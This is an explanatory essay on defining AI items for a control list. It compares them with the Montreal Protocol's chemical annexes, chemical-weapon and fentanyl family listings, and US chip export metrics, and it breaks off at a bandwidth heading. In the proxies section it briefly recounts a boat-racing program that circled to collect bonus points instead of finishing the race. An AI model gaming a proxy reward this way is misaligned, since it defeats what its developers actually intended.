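# Defining a controlled AI item as precisely as a listed chemical substance

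## What a control list needs from a definition

A control list is a legal list of the items to which a ban, quota, licence or reporting duty applies. Governments keep such lists for weapons, narcotics and toxic chemicals. The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out most of the gases that destroy the ozone layer. The control list in its annexes gives the chemical formula of each gas, so a laboratory can test a sample to find out whether the treaty covers it.

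In the 2020s governments began to write comparable lists for artificial intelligence (AI), and some researchers now want an AI treaty with the ozone agreement as one of its precedents. An AI item, whether a chip, a model or a dangerous ability, has no chemical formula, so drafters have had to define it by the speed of a chip, the amount of computation that went into a model, a test score or sometimes a product name. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues for a worldwide agreement, then turns to the practical questions it would have to settle, starting with what exactly the limits are and how to measure them.

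### What the list does

Forty-two states coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses) through the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the World Trade Organization, the members agree on what goes on the lists, and each then applies its own export controls to those items.

Suppose one entry covers computers above a certain speed. A firm that sells faster machines needs a licence, while a competitor whose machines are just below the limit does not. A customs officer has to establish the machine's speed and can ignore what the buyer plans to do with it. An engineer who wants to avoid the licence knows to reduce the speed. *Can We Rely on Law*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes staying just below the limit or redesigning the product as sellers' normal response to export controls.

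Wassenaar members therefore consider whether an item can be clearly defined when deciding whether to list it. Their selection criteria for dual-use goods include "the ability to make a clear and objective specification of the item" (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018). The other criteria concern whether buyers can get the item from non-members, whether states can effectively control its export, and whether another regime already covers it. Evans (2009) says in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* that all international cooperation on export controls rests on three assumptions, one of which is that the items can be defined.

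Export controls can partly do without a definition. In 2003 the members agreed to require authorisation for unlisted dual-use goods as well, if the goods are going to a country under an arms embargo and the authorities have told the exporter that the goods may serve a military purpose. Such a catch-all is hard to design around, but it does not give exporters the certainty that a list is meant to provide, because they cannot tell from the goods alone whether they need a licence.

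### Models, training and compute

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It consists of weights, which in a large model are many billions of numbers, and the code to run them. In training, a developer runs the model over a very large body of text or other data, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. Post-training follows this main run and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's edition of an international scientific assessment. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which chips compute a response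 to each request and the weights do not change.

Engineers measure the work of training a model in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives the safety report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would take a little under four months.

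To compare what models can do, testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

It also matters a great deal for any list that the weights are a file. Whoever holds them can copy them perfectly, send them abroad over the internet, and train them further, which produces different weights and possibly different abilities. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put these open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A published model has to be made only once, whereas the gases covered by a treaty have to be made again each year, in factories and by the tonne.

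### The four tests

Four questions help to compare a definition of an AI item with a chemical formula. They concern identity, measurability, link to harm and stability.

Identity is the question of whether two things are the same item. Every molecule of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and foam, has the same atoms in the same arrangement, whoever made it. A fine-tuned model has different weights from the original, and only a legal rule can decide whether it is still the same model.

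A definition is measurable if independent checkers reach the same answer. Two competent laboratories testing the same toy against the US limit for lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, should agree. But outsiders who want to know a model's training compute may have to monitor the developer's computers or take the developer's word. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the lead limit as an example. It also cites an earlier AI rule in New York that lets companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, and hardly any conclude that it does. The report adds that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, but learns the model's test results only afterwards and its number of users only after release. A duty to handle training data in a certain way is of little use if the developer finds out after release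 that the duty applied.

Link to harm is how closely the definition tracks the danger. A kilogram of CFC-11 that escapes into the air does about the same damage to the ozone layer regardless of who released it or why. With AI, the setting matters. In *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) object to compute as a measure of risk partly because a small model can do harm in a sensitive setting. The drafter also has to know which harm is at issue. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) states the general principle that an intervention is likely to work better the more precisely policymakers can identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

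A definition also needs to be stable, meaning that it still works years later. Even chemical lists meet this need only partly. Industry adopted HFCs as substitutes because these gases spare the ozone layer, but they turned out to be very strong greenhouse gases. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that the parties added them to the list in 2016. The definitions of substances already on the list, such as CFC-11, did not change. For AI, Fauchet expects any standard that countries agree on today to need revision within a year or two.

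These tests conflict. The definition "a model that could help to kill thousands of people" is closely tied to harm, but no inspector could apply it consistently. "A model trained with more than a set number of operations" is far easier to check but is a much weaker indicator of danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes the same trade-off in criteria for when states might relax a treaty limit on AI. The criteria that were easier to verify were generally less accurate, because nobody can determine unambiguously how far safety research or society's resilience has progressed. The ozone treaty largely avoids this problem because chemists can test a sample for the very molecule that does the damage.

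### Proxies and their errors

When drafters cannot measure a danger, they choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates this with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's hypothetical rule "no vehicles in the park". Vehicles are presumably a proxy for accidents, fumes or noise. If diesel fumes are the only concern, the rule is over-inclusive, because it bans vehicles that emit none. If loud music is the concern, it is under-inclusive, because people can carry speakers in on foot.

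A definition with either error can still be useful. The article takes its defence of proxies from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, who uses the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Some people drive safely above 55 and others drive dangerously below it, but drivers and police can apply the number far more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

Suppose there are 100 models in the world, 10 of which could give serious help with a cyberattack. Regulators cannot observe this directly, so they list every model above a threshold of training compute. Twenty models are above it, 8 of them dangerous, so the list includes 12 harmless models (over-inclusion) and misses 2 dangerous ones (under-inclusion). Industry complains, and the regulators raise the threshold until only 9 models remain above it, 6 of them dangerous. The list now includes only 3 harmless models but misses 4 dangerous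 ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulators would need a proxy that tracks danger more closely than compute does.

Both errors can get worse at the same time, even if the rule doesn't change. Suppose the regulators had left the line where it was. As computation gets cheaper, more firms can afford a large training run, and the list comes to include 30 harmless models. Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same abilities out of less computation, and 9 dangerous models now sit below the line.

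The Institute for Law & AI article uses the term "governance misspecification" for the general failure in which a rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose, either because the drafters chose a poor proxy or because the technology changed. The term comes from AI research, where developers often reward a system for a proxy that is easy to count. Researchers at OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and did not finish the race.

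Several of the article's legal cases depend on the wording of a single phrase. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built a missile that travelled part of the way round and came down before completing a circuit. By the usual meaning of the word, it was never in orbit, and the Soviets did not agree to a ban that mentioned fractional orbital missiles until 1979. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the term technically covered any new car with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a longer definition.

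The closest precedent for AI is the export control on computers. To keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons, the US government in 1991 restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers quickly overtook that figure. Officials raised it in 1994, 1996 and 1999 and three more times in 2000, when it reached 85 billion, more than 400 times the original. By the late 1990s buyers could also link many cheap machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, a problem that raising the number could not solve. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006. The measure still met the requirements of identity and measurability reasonably well, because a machine's theoretical speed was as easy to calculate in 2005 as in 1991,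 but it had lost its link to harm.

The article recommends stating the purpose in the text of the rule, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves that purpose, giving officials the power to update the proxy quickly, and avoiding proxies where a direct rule would work. It concedes that agencies often treat periodic reviews as a formality. An international list is also harder to update quickly, because many governments must accept the change.

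### Who compares AI with ozone

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success partly to its clearly defined scope. The paper's own definition is much looser. It proposes that the international AI summits concentrate on "advanced AI", meaning systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones "today". If "today" means 2025, the category will include more and more ordinary products as the technology advances. If it means the day on which someone applies the definition, a model can drop out because a competitor has released a better one. The definition may be good enough for setting a summit's agenda, but a licensing officer could not use it.

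Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presents a draft treaty and cites the ozone agreement and nuclear, chemical and biological arms control as precedents for such restrictions. He also acknowledges differences, comparing a CFC market of around $10 billion at the time with the $4 trillion stock-market value of the chip designer Nvidia. The comparison is rough, since annual sales and share prices are different quantities, but the gap is plainly large. His remark about dual use, that more powerful AI systems are more dangerous, bears more directly on definitions. A manufacturer could take the CFC out of a refrigerator and still sell the refrigerator, but if the ability that AI customers pay for is also the hazard, a drafter has no separate ingredient to list.

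*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to the conditions around it, namely scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It warns that AI moves faster and involves more kinds of actor. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, made a podcast episode on the subject with Susan Solomon, a scientist who studied the ozone hole in the 1980s.

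Josephine Schwab, who writes about what AI policy can learn from climate policy, argues that the ozone treaty worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators to act on. She similarly suggests making particular capability benchmarks legally binding, though she grants that fast progress has made them hard to set. Her comparison is a little too simple, because ozone scientists supplied two kinds of measurement. Instruments on the ground and in orbit measured how much ozone was left, and chemical analysis showed whether a given cylinder held a listed gas. A binding AI benchmark would have to both warn of the danger and identify the item that the law restricts.

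## How the ozone treaty lists a substance

The Montreal Protocol defines a "controlled substance" in one paragraph, Article 1(4), which relies on a set of annexes. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which runs the treaty's secretariat, gives the current wording in *Article 1*.

### The definition

A controlled substance must be listed in Annex A, B, C, E or F. The treaty does not cover an unlisted gas, even one that destroys ozone, and it covers a listed gas even if the owner never releases any. Annex D is not among these annexes because it lists products, such as refrigerators and aerosols, for a separate rule on trade with countries that have not joined.

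The treaty covers a listed substance whether it exists "alone or in a mixture". Many refrigerants are blends, and without these words a seller could avoid the controls by mixing a listed gas with something else. Countries count only the listed part of a mixture. If HCFC-22 is the only listed gas in a blend and makes up 40 per cent of it, ten tonnes of the blend count as four controlled tonnes.

The definition also includes isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms joined in a different arrangement. For example, the formula C₂F₃Cl₃ in Annex A fits both CFC-113, in which both carbon atoms hold chlorine, and CFC-113a, in which all three chlorine atoms sit on one carbon. The 1987 text did not mention isomers, so it was unclear whether the formula covered both. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records that the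 parties decided at their second meeting to read the definition as including isomers, unless an annex makes an exception. In Annex B, a note to the entry for methyl chloroform, C₂H₃Cl₃, excludes its isomer 1,1,2-trichloroethane.

Lastly, the definition excludes a substance in a manufactured product, but not one in a container that serves only for transport or storage. This exclusion needed more explanation than the chemistry did, because a fire extinguisher and a steel cylinder may hold the same halon, and someone has to decide which of them is the product. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988) considered two physical criteria, the size of the container and whether a user can refill it, but rejected both because bulk containers and products come in all sizes and either may be refillable. The group chose the container's purpose as the criterion instead, and the parties adopted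 its wording at their first meeting. If the user has to move the gas into other equipment before using it, the container is only storage and the gas is controlled. If releasing the gas from the container is itself the use, as with a spray can, the container is a product and the gas is exempt.

A laboratory can identify the halon in either vessel but cannot tell from a sample which rule applies, so even in this treaty the chemical formula only partly determines a substance's legal treatment. An AI list would need a comparable rule for a listed model that reaches customers inside another company's software.

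### The 1987 list and its arithmetic

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) had only eight entries in its original annex. Five were CFCs (compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine), and three were halons, which contain bromine and were used mainly to fight fires. Each entry has an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the ozone loss that a kilogram of the substance causes relative to a kilogram of CFC-11.

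| Group | Substance | Formula | ODP in the 1987 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | CFC-11 | CFCl₃ | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-12 | CF₂Cl₂ | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-113 | C₂F₃Cl₃ | 0.8 |
| I | CFC-114 | C₂F₄Cl₂ | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-115 | C₂F₅Cl | 0.6 |
| II | halon-1211 | CF₂BrCl | 3.0 |
| II | halon-1301 | CF₃Br | 10.0 |
| II | halon-2402 | C₂F₄Br₂ | to be determined |

The treaty limits what it terms a country's calculated levels, and Article 3 explains how to work them out. For each group, the country multiplies its annual production of each substance by that substance's ODP and adds up the results. Suppose it makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year. Its calculated level of production for Group I is

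(100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 ODP-weighted tonnes.

Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, all weighted in the same way. If the country also imports 20 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 30 tonnes of CFC-11 to another party, its consumption is 140 + 20 − 30 = 130. Since 1993, countries have not been allowed to subtract exports to states outside the treaty.

The limits apply to the group's total. Under the 1987 schedule, an industrialised country that consumed 200 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could consume 160 a year from July 1993 and 100 a year from July 1998. It could choose which CFCs to cut, and cutting 50 tonnes of CFC-115 counted the same as cutting 30 tonnes of CFC-11. It could not offset CFCs against halons, because halons form their own group.

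Under the treaty, a gas's formula therefore determines whether a country has to count it, and its ODP determines how heavily it counts. Chemists can establish the formula with near certainty, but they can't be as certain of the ODP.

### Identifying a substance

A customs officer usually starts with the paperwork, which should list a tariff code and a chemical or trade name. Trade names caused trouble early on because the same gas was sold under many brands. In 1991 the parties asked their technical panel for a full list of brand names, including those of mixtures, and the secretariat sent it to all governments in March 1992. Chemists also use the registry numbers that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to known compounds. *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs* (Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2022), an annex to that year's scientific assessment of the ozone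 layer, lists these numbers alongside the formulas, though some rarer compounds have none.

If the officer doubts the label, a portable analyser can identify the common refrigerants by the infrared light they absorb. For a more thorough test, a laboratory can pass the sample through a long, thin column in which different compounds travel at different speeds (gas chromatography), then break up the molecules of each and weigh the fragments (mass spectrometry). Isomers can produce similar fragments, but a suitable column separates them. The chemist compares the results with those for a known sample.

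The test does not require the manufacturer's cooperation. A second laboratory in another country can repeat it, and a false label does not affect the result. Outsiders have no such test for a model's training compute.

Chemical analysis cannot establish every fact the treaty depends on. Well-purified recycled CFC-12 is the same substance as new CFC-12, but recycled gas does not count as production under Article 1(5). A laboratory also cannot determine how many tonnes a country made last year, so the secretariat relies on the annual figures that each government reports.

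### Estimates and ranges

A footnote in UNEP's *Annex A* describes the ODPs as "estimates based on existing knowledge", which the parties will review from time to time. The reason is clear from how scientists calculate them. For a gas containing chlorine, Burkholder and colleagues give a formula of this form:

ODP = (n ÷ 3) × (f ÷ f of CFC-11) × (τ ÷ τ of CFC-11) × (M of CFC-11 ÷ M)

Here n is the number of chlorine atoms in the molecule (CFC-11 has three), f describes how readily the molecule releases its chlorine in the stratosphere, τ is the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere, and M is its molecular mass. The calculation includes an extra factor of 60 for bromine, because a bromine atom destroys far more ozone than a chlorine atom. Anyone can work out n and M from the chemical formula. Estimates of f and τ depend on measurements and atmospheric models, and they change as the science improves.

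The parties have revised a listed figure at least once. In 1995 they cut the ODP of methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to fumigate soil, from 0.7 to 0.6, as UNEP's *Annex III* records. A thousand tonnes then counted as 600 weighted tonnes instead of 700. The practical effect was probably small, since methyl bromide is the only substance in its group and a country's limit is a percentage of its own earlier consumption. If the country applies the new figure to both years, the change cancels out. In a group of several substances, a revision would change how much of one a country could swap for another within its limit.

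A substance's legal ODP can also come to differ from the scientific estimate. Burkholder and colleagues caution that some of their values differ from the treaty's because they draw on newer data and methods. A US government web page on HCFCs, *Class II Ozone-depleting Substances*, dealt with this by listing ODPs in three columns: one from the treaty, one from US regulations and one from the 2006 scientific assessment. A company checking its legal obligations has to use the column that legally applies, even if scientists now prefer a different value.

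The entries for HCFCs are looser still. These gases contain hydrogen as well as chlorine and fluorine, so they break down sooner than CFCs, and industry used them as interim substitutes. Annex C, as printed in *The Montreal Protocol*, lists them as 34 molecular formulas and gives the number of isomers each includes, 274 in total. For most formulas, it also gives a range of ODPs, from the estimate for the mildest isomer to the estimate for the worst. HCFC-235 has nine isomers and a range of 0.03 to 0.52. A country must use the highest value, so the mildest isomer of HCFC-235 counts at about 17 times its estimated effect.

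The annex gives individual values for the most commercially important isomers, and one of these values falls outside the range for its group. HCFC-141 has a range of 0.005 to 0.07, and according to a footnote, the upper figure is the estimate for its most damaging isomer. Yet HCFC-141b, one of the three isomers, is listed at 0.11. This is partly because, according to the footnote, single values come from calculations based on laboratory measurements, while ranges come from less certain estimates. The inconsistency has caused no doubt about whether the treaty covers HCFC-141b. The parties listed the group by formula, so accepting a rough figure for its harm did not make the identity of the gases any less certain.

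### Exemptions that depend on use

Some exemptions depend on how people use a gas. The largest is for feedstock, a substance that a factory uses up entirely in making other chemicals. Chemical companies make some CFCs and HCFCs for this purpose, and the treaty does not count them as production because the process is supposed to destroy the molecules. The 1987 text subtracted from production only the amounts that a country destroyed with approved technologies. The parties agreed on the feedstock exemption at their first meeting and later wrote it into Article 1(5).

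Two tonnes of the same gas from the same plant can therefore have different legal status depending on the buyer, so each government has to keep accounts to tell them apart. The exemption also rests on the assumption that little of the gas escapes. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 scientific assessment found higher than expected emissions of HFCs, HCFCs and some CFCs still used as feedstock.

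The parties also agreed in 1992 to disregard "insignificant quantities" that a factory produces by accident or that remain in another chemical as trace impurities, but they set no number for "insignificant". Methyl bromide also has an exemption by purpose, since a country may leave out the amounts it uses to fumigate goods for quarantine and before shipment. In all these cases the molecule is easy to identify, but officials have to rely on records or judgement to decide whether the controls apply.

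### Ozone depleters outside the annexes

The list also omits some substances that destroy ozone. Burkholder and colleagues' tables include nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soil, among the key ozone-depleting substances, but no annex lists it. A kilogram of it does less than a fiftieth as much damage as a kilogram of CFC-11, but people emit so much that its total effect exceeds that of any listed gas emitted today. The treaty works mainly by limiting manufacture, and this would do little to reduce emissions from soil.

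N-propyl bromide, a solvent for cleaning metal parts, has an estimated ODP of 0.02 to 0.10, comparable to many HCFCs. Dichloromethane, another solvent, contains two chlorine atoms per molecule. Both break down within weeks or months, and their effect depends on how much reaches the stratosphere first. Burkholder and colleagues explain that the ODPs of such short-lived gases vary with the place and time of emission, so any single figure is only representative. A kilogram may do more harm if it escapes in the tropics, where rising air carries it up quickly, than at higher latitudes. A single ODP in an annex cannot show this variation. CFC-11 is convenient to control because it is long-lived, so the damage per kilogram is fixed.

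The annexes also omit Halon-1202, for a reason other than short life, even though its estimated ODP of 1.25 is higher than that of CFC-11. Chemists can identify all four of these substances as reliably as any listed gas, so a lack of precision cannot explain their absence. A list of exact names covers only the molecules that governments have chosen to name.

### HFCs and a second measure of harm

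HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine, so their ODP would be practically zero. The parties therefore needed a different weight when they added HFCs to the list as greenhouse gases in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) adds a new Annex F, which lists 18 HFCs and gives each a global warming potential, the warming it causes over 100 years relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide.

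The treaty again multiplies each quantity by a weight, which for HFCs is the warming potential. HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars, has a warming potential of 1,430, so a hundred tonnes counts as 143,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A hundred tonnes of HFC-32, at 675, counts as 67,500. Industrialised countries have to reduce their weighted total in steps to 15 per cent of a baseline by 2036. The entries for HFCs are more exact than those for HCFCs, because Annex F gives the structure of each molecule. It lists HFC-134 as CHF₂CHF₂ and its isomer HFC-134a as CH₂FCF₃, with separate warming potentials.

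The weights in Annex F also come from an older climate assessment, and the next assessment changed some of them. In tables from the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), that compare the two, HFC-134a falls from 1,430 to 1,300, and HFC-41, a minor gas, rises from 92 to 116. The parties also added warming potentials for CFCs and HCFCs, but not for every HCFC. Where a figure is missing, it counts as zero under the annex until the parties supply one. For uncertain ODPs, by contrast, a country has to use the highest estimate.

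The Kigali Amendment changed the purpose of the list. In 1990, an official deciding whether a substance belonged in the annexes would have looked for damage to ozone and had good reason to leave out HFC-134a.

### Adjustment and amendment

The parties can change the treaty by adjustment, which deals with substances already on the list, or by amendment, which can add or remove a substance. Both procedures start from the scientific and technical assessments that the parties commission at least every four years. The full version of the next scientific assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

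Article 2(9) of the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out how an adjustment works.

1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they may vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
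4. The treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies all parties of the decision. Six months later it binds every one of them, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

If 150 parties vote and 100 of them are developing countries, those 100 make up two-thirds but cannot pass an adjustment alone, because at least 26 of the other 50 must also agree. The 1987 rule instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest users more weight.

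An adjustment can change an ODP, a warming potential, or the amount and timing of a reduction. The parties have used adjustments mostly to speed up reductions. In 1995 they set 2010 as the end date for methyl bromide in industrialised countries, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows, and two years later they moved the date forward to 2005. In 2007 they also used an adjustment to tighten the limits on HCFCs.

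Adding a molecule takes longer. Under Article 2(10), it follows the amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention, the 1985 agreement under which governments negotiated the Protocol. The proposal again goes out six months ahead, and the parties seek consensus before they resort to a two-thirds vote. But the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The original Article 2(10) let a decision to add or remove a substance take effect after a two-thirds vote, but the parties deleted that provision in their 1990 London amendment.

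The November 1992 meeting in Copenhagen used both procedures. According to the Ozone Secretariat's handbook, the adjustments took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993. The amendment, which added HCFCs and methyl bromide to the controls, could take effect only after at least 20 parties had ratified it, and it applied only to parties that had ratified. The Kigali amendment also needed 20 ratifications. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, and it takes effect for each further country 90 days after that country ratifies. Its ban on trade in HFCs with countries outside the agreement cannot start before 2033 and requires 70 ratifications.

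The boundary between the two procedures was a problem even before the treaty entered into force. When scientists recommended an ODP of 6.0 for halon-2402 in 1988, the parties had to decide which procedure they needed to replace the words "to be determined" with that number. Some delegates in the working group thought a notification would be enough, because the negotiators had always meant to fill the gap. The group's lawyers advised that the parties could either amend the annex or agree by consensus that the number completed it. One delegation wanted to consider the figure together with possible new values for CFC-114 and CFC-115.

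Governments accept in advance that a majority may revise numbers and dates for gases they have already agreed to control, but they keep the right to refuse new ones. This division is sensible and suits a field in which new substances come into use over years or decades. The drafters of AI rules have to decide which changes belong in the fast procedure when a new item may appear within months.

### Chemical lists by family and by purpose

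CFC makers had little room to avoid the list by altering a molecule slightly, because a refrigerant has to boil at the right temperature without being too toxic or flammable, and only a limited number of compounds qualify. Makers of nerve agents and synthetic drugs have more freedom, because many variants of a molecule can have a similar effect on the body. Two other legal regimes therefore describe whole families of molecules.

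The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, has three schedules of chemicals, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1. Some entries name one substance, while others fix the core of a molecule and allow the attached groups to vary within stated limits. The first entry in Schedule 1 covers the family of the nerve agent sarin. One of its two variable parts may be any of four small groups, and the other may contain up to ten carbon atoms in any arrangement. Even without ring-shaped groups, the entry covers more than 3,500 molecules, most of which nobody has ever made. If a chemist adds a carbon atom to sarin, the entry still covers the result, whereas a list of individual names would need a new line.

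Membership in a family is still fairly easy to check. The laboratory identifies the molecule, then a chemist compares its structure with the description, and two competent chemists should agree. But a family is less closely linked to harm, since toxicity varies within it and the entry covers members that would make poor weapons. A maker can also still change the core to produce a molecule that falls outside the family.

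The convention's ban is based on a general definition rather than on its schedules. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and water companies use it every day, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb to poison people. This definition already covers molecules that have not been invented yet, and it follows the danger more closely than any formula could. But testing a sample of chlorine cannot show what its owner intends. Inspectors must infer intent from quantities, equipment, records and sometimes the remains of a munition, and governments can dispute their conclusions for years.

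The schedules set out what governments and companies must declare and where inspectors should look. Their weakness became plain in 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent. The convention's definition by purpose already made such agents illegal as weapons, but they were not in the schedules, so nobody had a routine duty to declare them. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add two families of Novichok agents, one further individual compound and a class of toxic carbamates. These were the first additions since the convention was written, and they took effect in June 2020. A list like the ozone treaty's, with no general definition behind it, could not have prohibited the agents before they were added.

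The United States began listing drugs by chemical family after trying narrower and broader definitions. In the 2010s, illicit laboratories sold unlisted variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid with medical uses. Each time the Drug Enforcement Administration listed one variant, the laboratories could switch to another. Prosecutors could also use a 1986 law on analogues, which covers substances "substantially similar" to a listed drug in structure and effect. But expert witnesses often disagreed about whether two molecules were similar enough, so a seller might not learn until the trial whether the law applied.

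In February 2018 the agency placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in its strictest category by temporary order, and Congress made the rule permanent in July 2025. The definition describes five kinds of change to particular parts of the fentanyl molecule. It covers any substance that one or more of these changes would produce, unless the substance is already listed under another entry. Chemists can apply this definition far more consistently than a test of substantial similarity, and it includes variants that nobody has yet sold.

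The rule requires no proof that a particular variant acts like fentanyl. Tests have found that some substances in the class have little or no opioid effect, and researchers objected that the strict controls would hinder the search for useful medicines among them, including possible antidotes. The 2025 law eased some of the requirements for research but kept the definition. A list of individually tested drugs would have avoided covering harmless substances, but it would always have lagged behind new variants.

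The sarin entry and the fentanyl rule both depend on chemists knowing roughly which part of the molecule matters, so a drafter can specify that part and let the rest vary. People drafting AI controls have no comparable part to specify, because two models with the same dangerous ability may have entirely different weights.

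## Chips: listing hardware by measured performance

Chips are more like chemical substances than any other item on AI control lists. They are physical objects that customs officers can count and nobody can send over the internet. Developers train and run the largest models on specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Since 2022 the United States has listed these chips by a published measure of speed. US officials had already tried two other measures on computers, and both went out of date.

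### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

The first measure was composite theoretical performance (CTP), used for the old supercomputer limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that from 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Exporters needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan. For China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The civilian limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in October 2000 and, after another increase, to 190,000 in 2002, nearly a thousand times the original 195.

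Officials chose these figures largely by looking at what was on sale, although the limit had started as a proxy for danger. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justified the October 2000 increase by citing technological progress in the computer industry. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor. The new limit was just high enough to let through a popular server with 32 Itaniums, which ran at 190,000 MTOPS. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected that officials had considered which machines were available but had not established which military uses each level of speed would permit.

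The computing speed that weapons designers needed had not risen as quickly. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. By 2004, an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Three reviews in 2000 and 2001 recommended abandoning the measure. One, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that no single parameter could adequately measure a system's performance, because buyers could link ordinary machines together. Defenders replied that an imperfect measure that everyone could apply was better than none.

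The Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement for CTP in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export controls on dual-use goods, gave its reasons in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau had found CTP hard to calculate. CTP also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in bulk for multimedia, so it could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. And it did not adequately distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more valuable for national security work.

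The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only operations on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, the format for precise scientific work. The exporter multiplies the machine's peak speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the limit was 0.75 WT. A two-teraflop vector machine exceeded the limit at 1.8 WT, while a two-teraflop cluster of ordinary processors was under it at 0.6 WT. The weights made APP a closer measure of the danger, although the bureau described the 0.3 as a rough approximation.

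This limit soon needed raising too. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* quotes a US rule implementing an increase agreed in December 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) expected a single processor to reach 2 WT, more than twice the 2006 limit for a whole computer.

APP is also a poor measure of how quickly a chip can train an AI model. Training rarely needs 64-bit precision, and developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip with no 64-bit circuits would have an APP of zero, however quickly it could train a model. Officials had excluded operations on shorter numbers in 2006 because they inflated the score, but AI training came to rely on those operations.

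### The bandwidth limit of 2022

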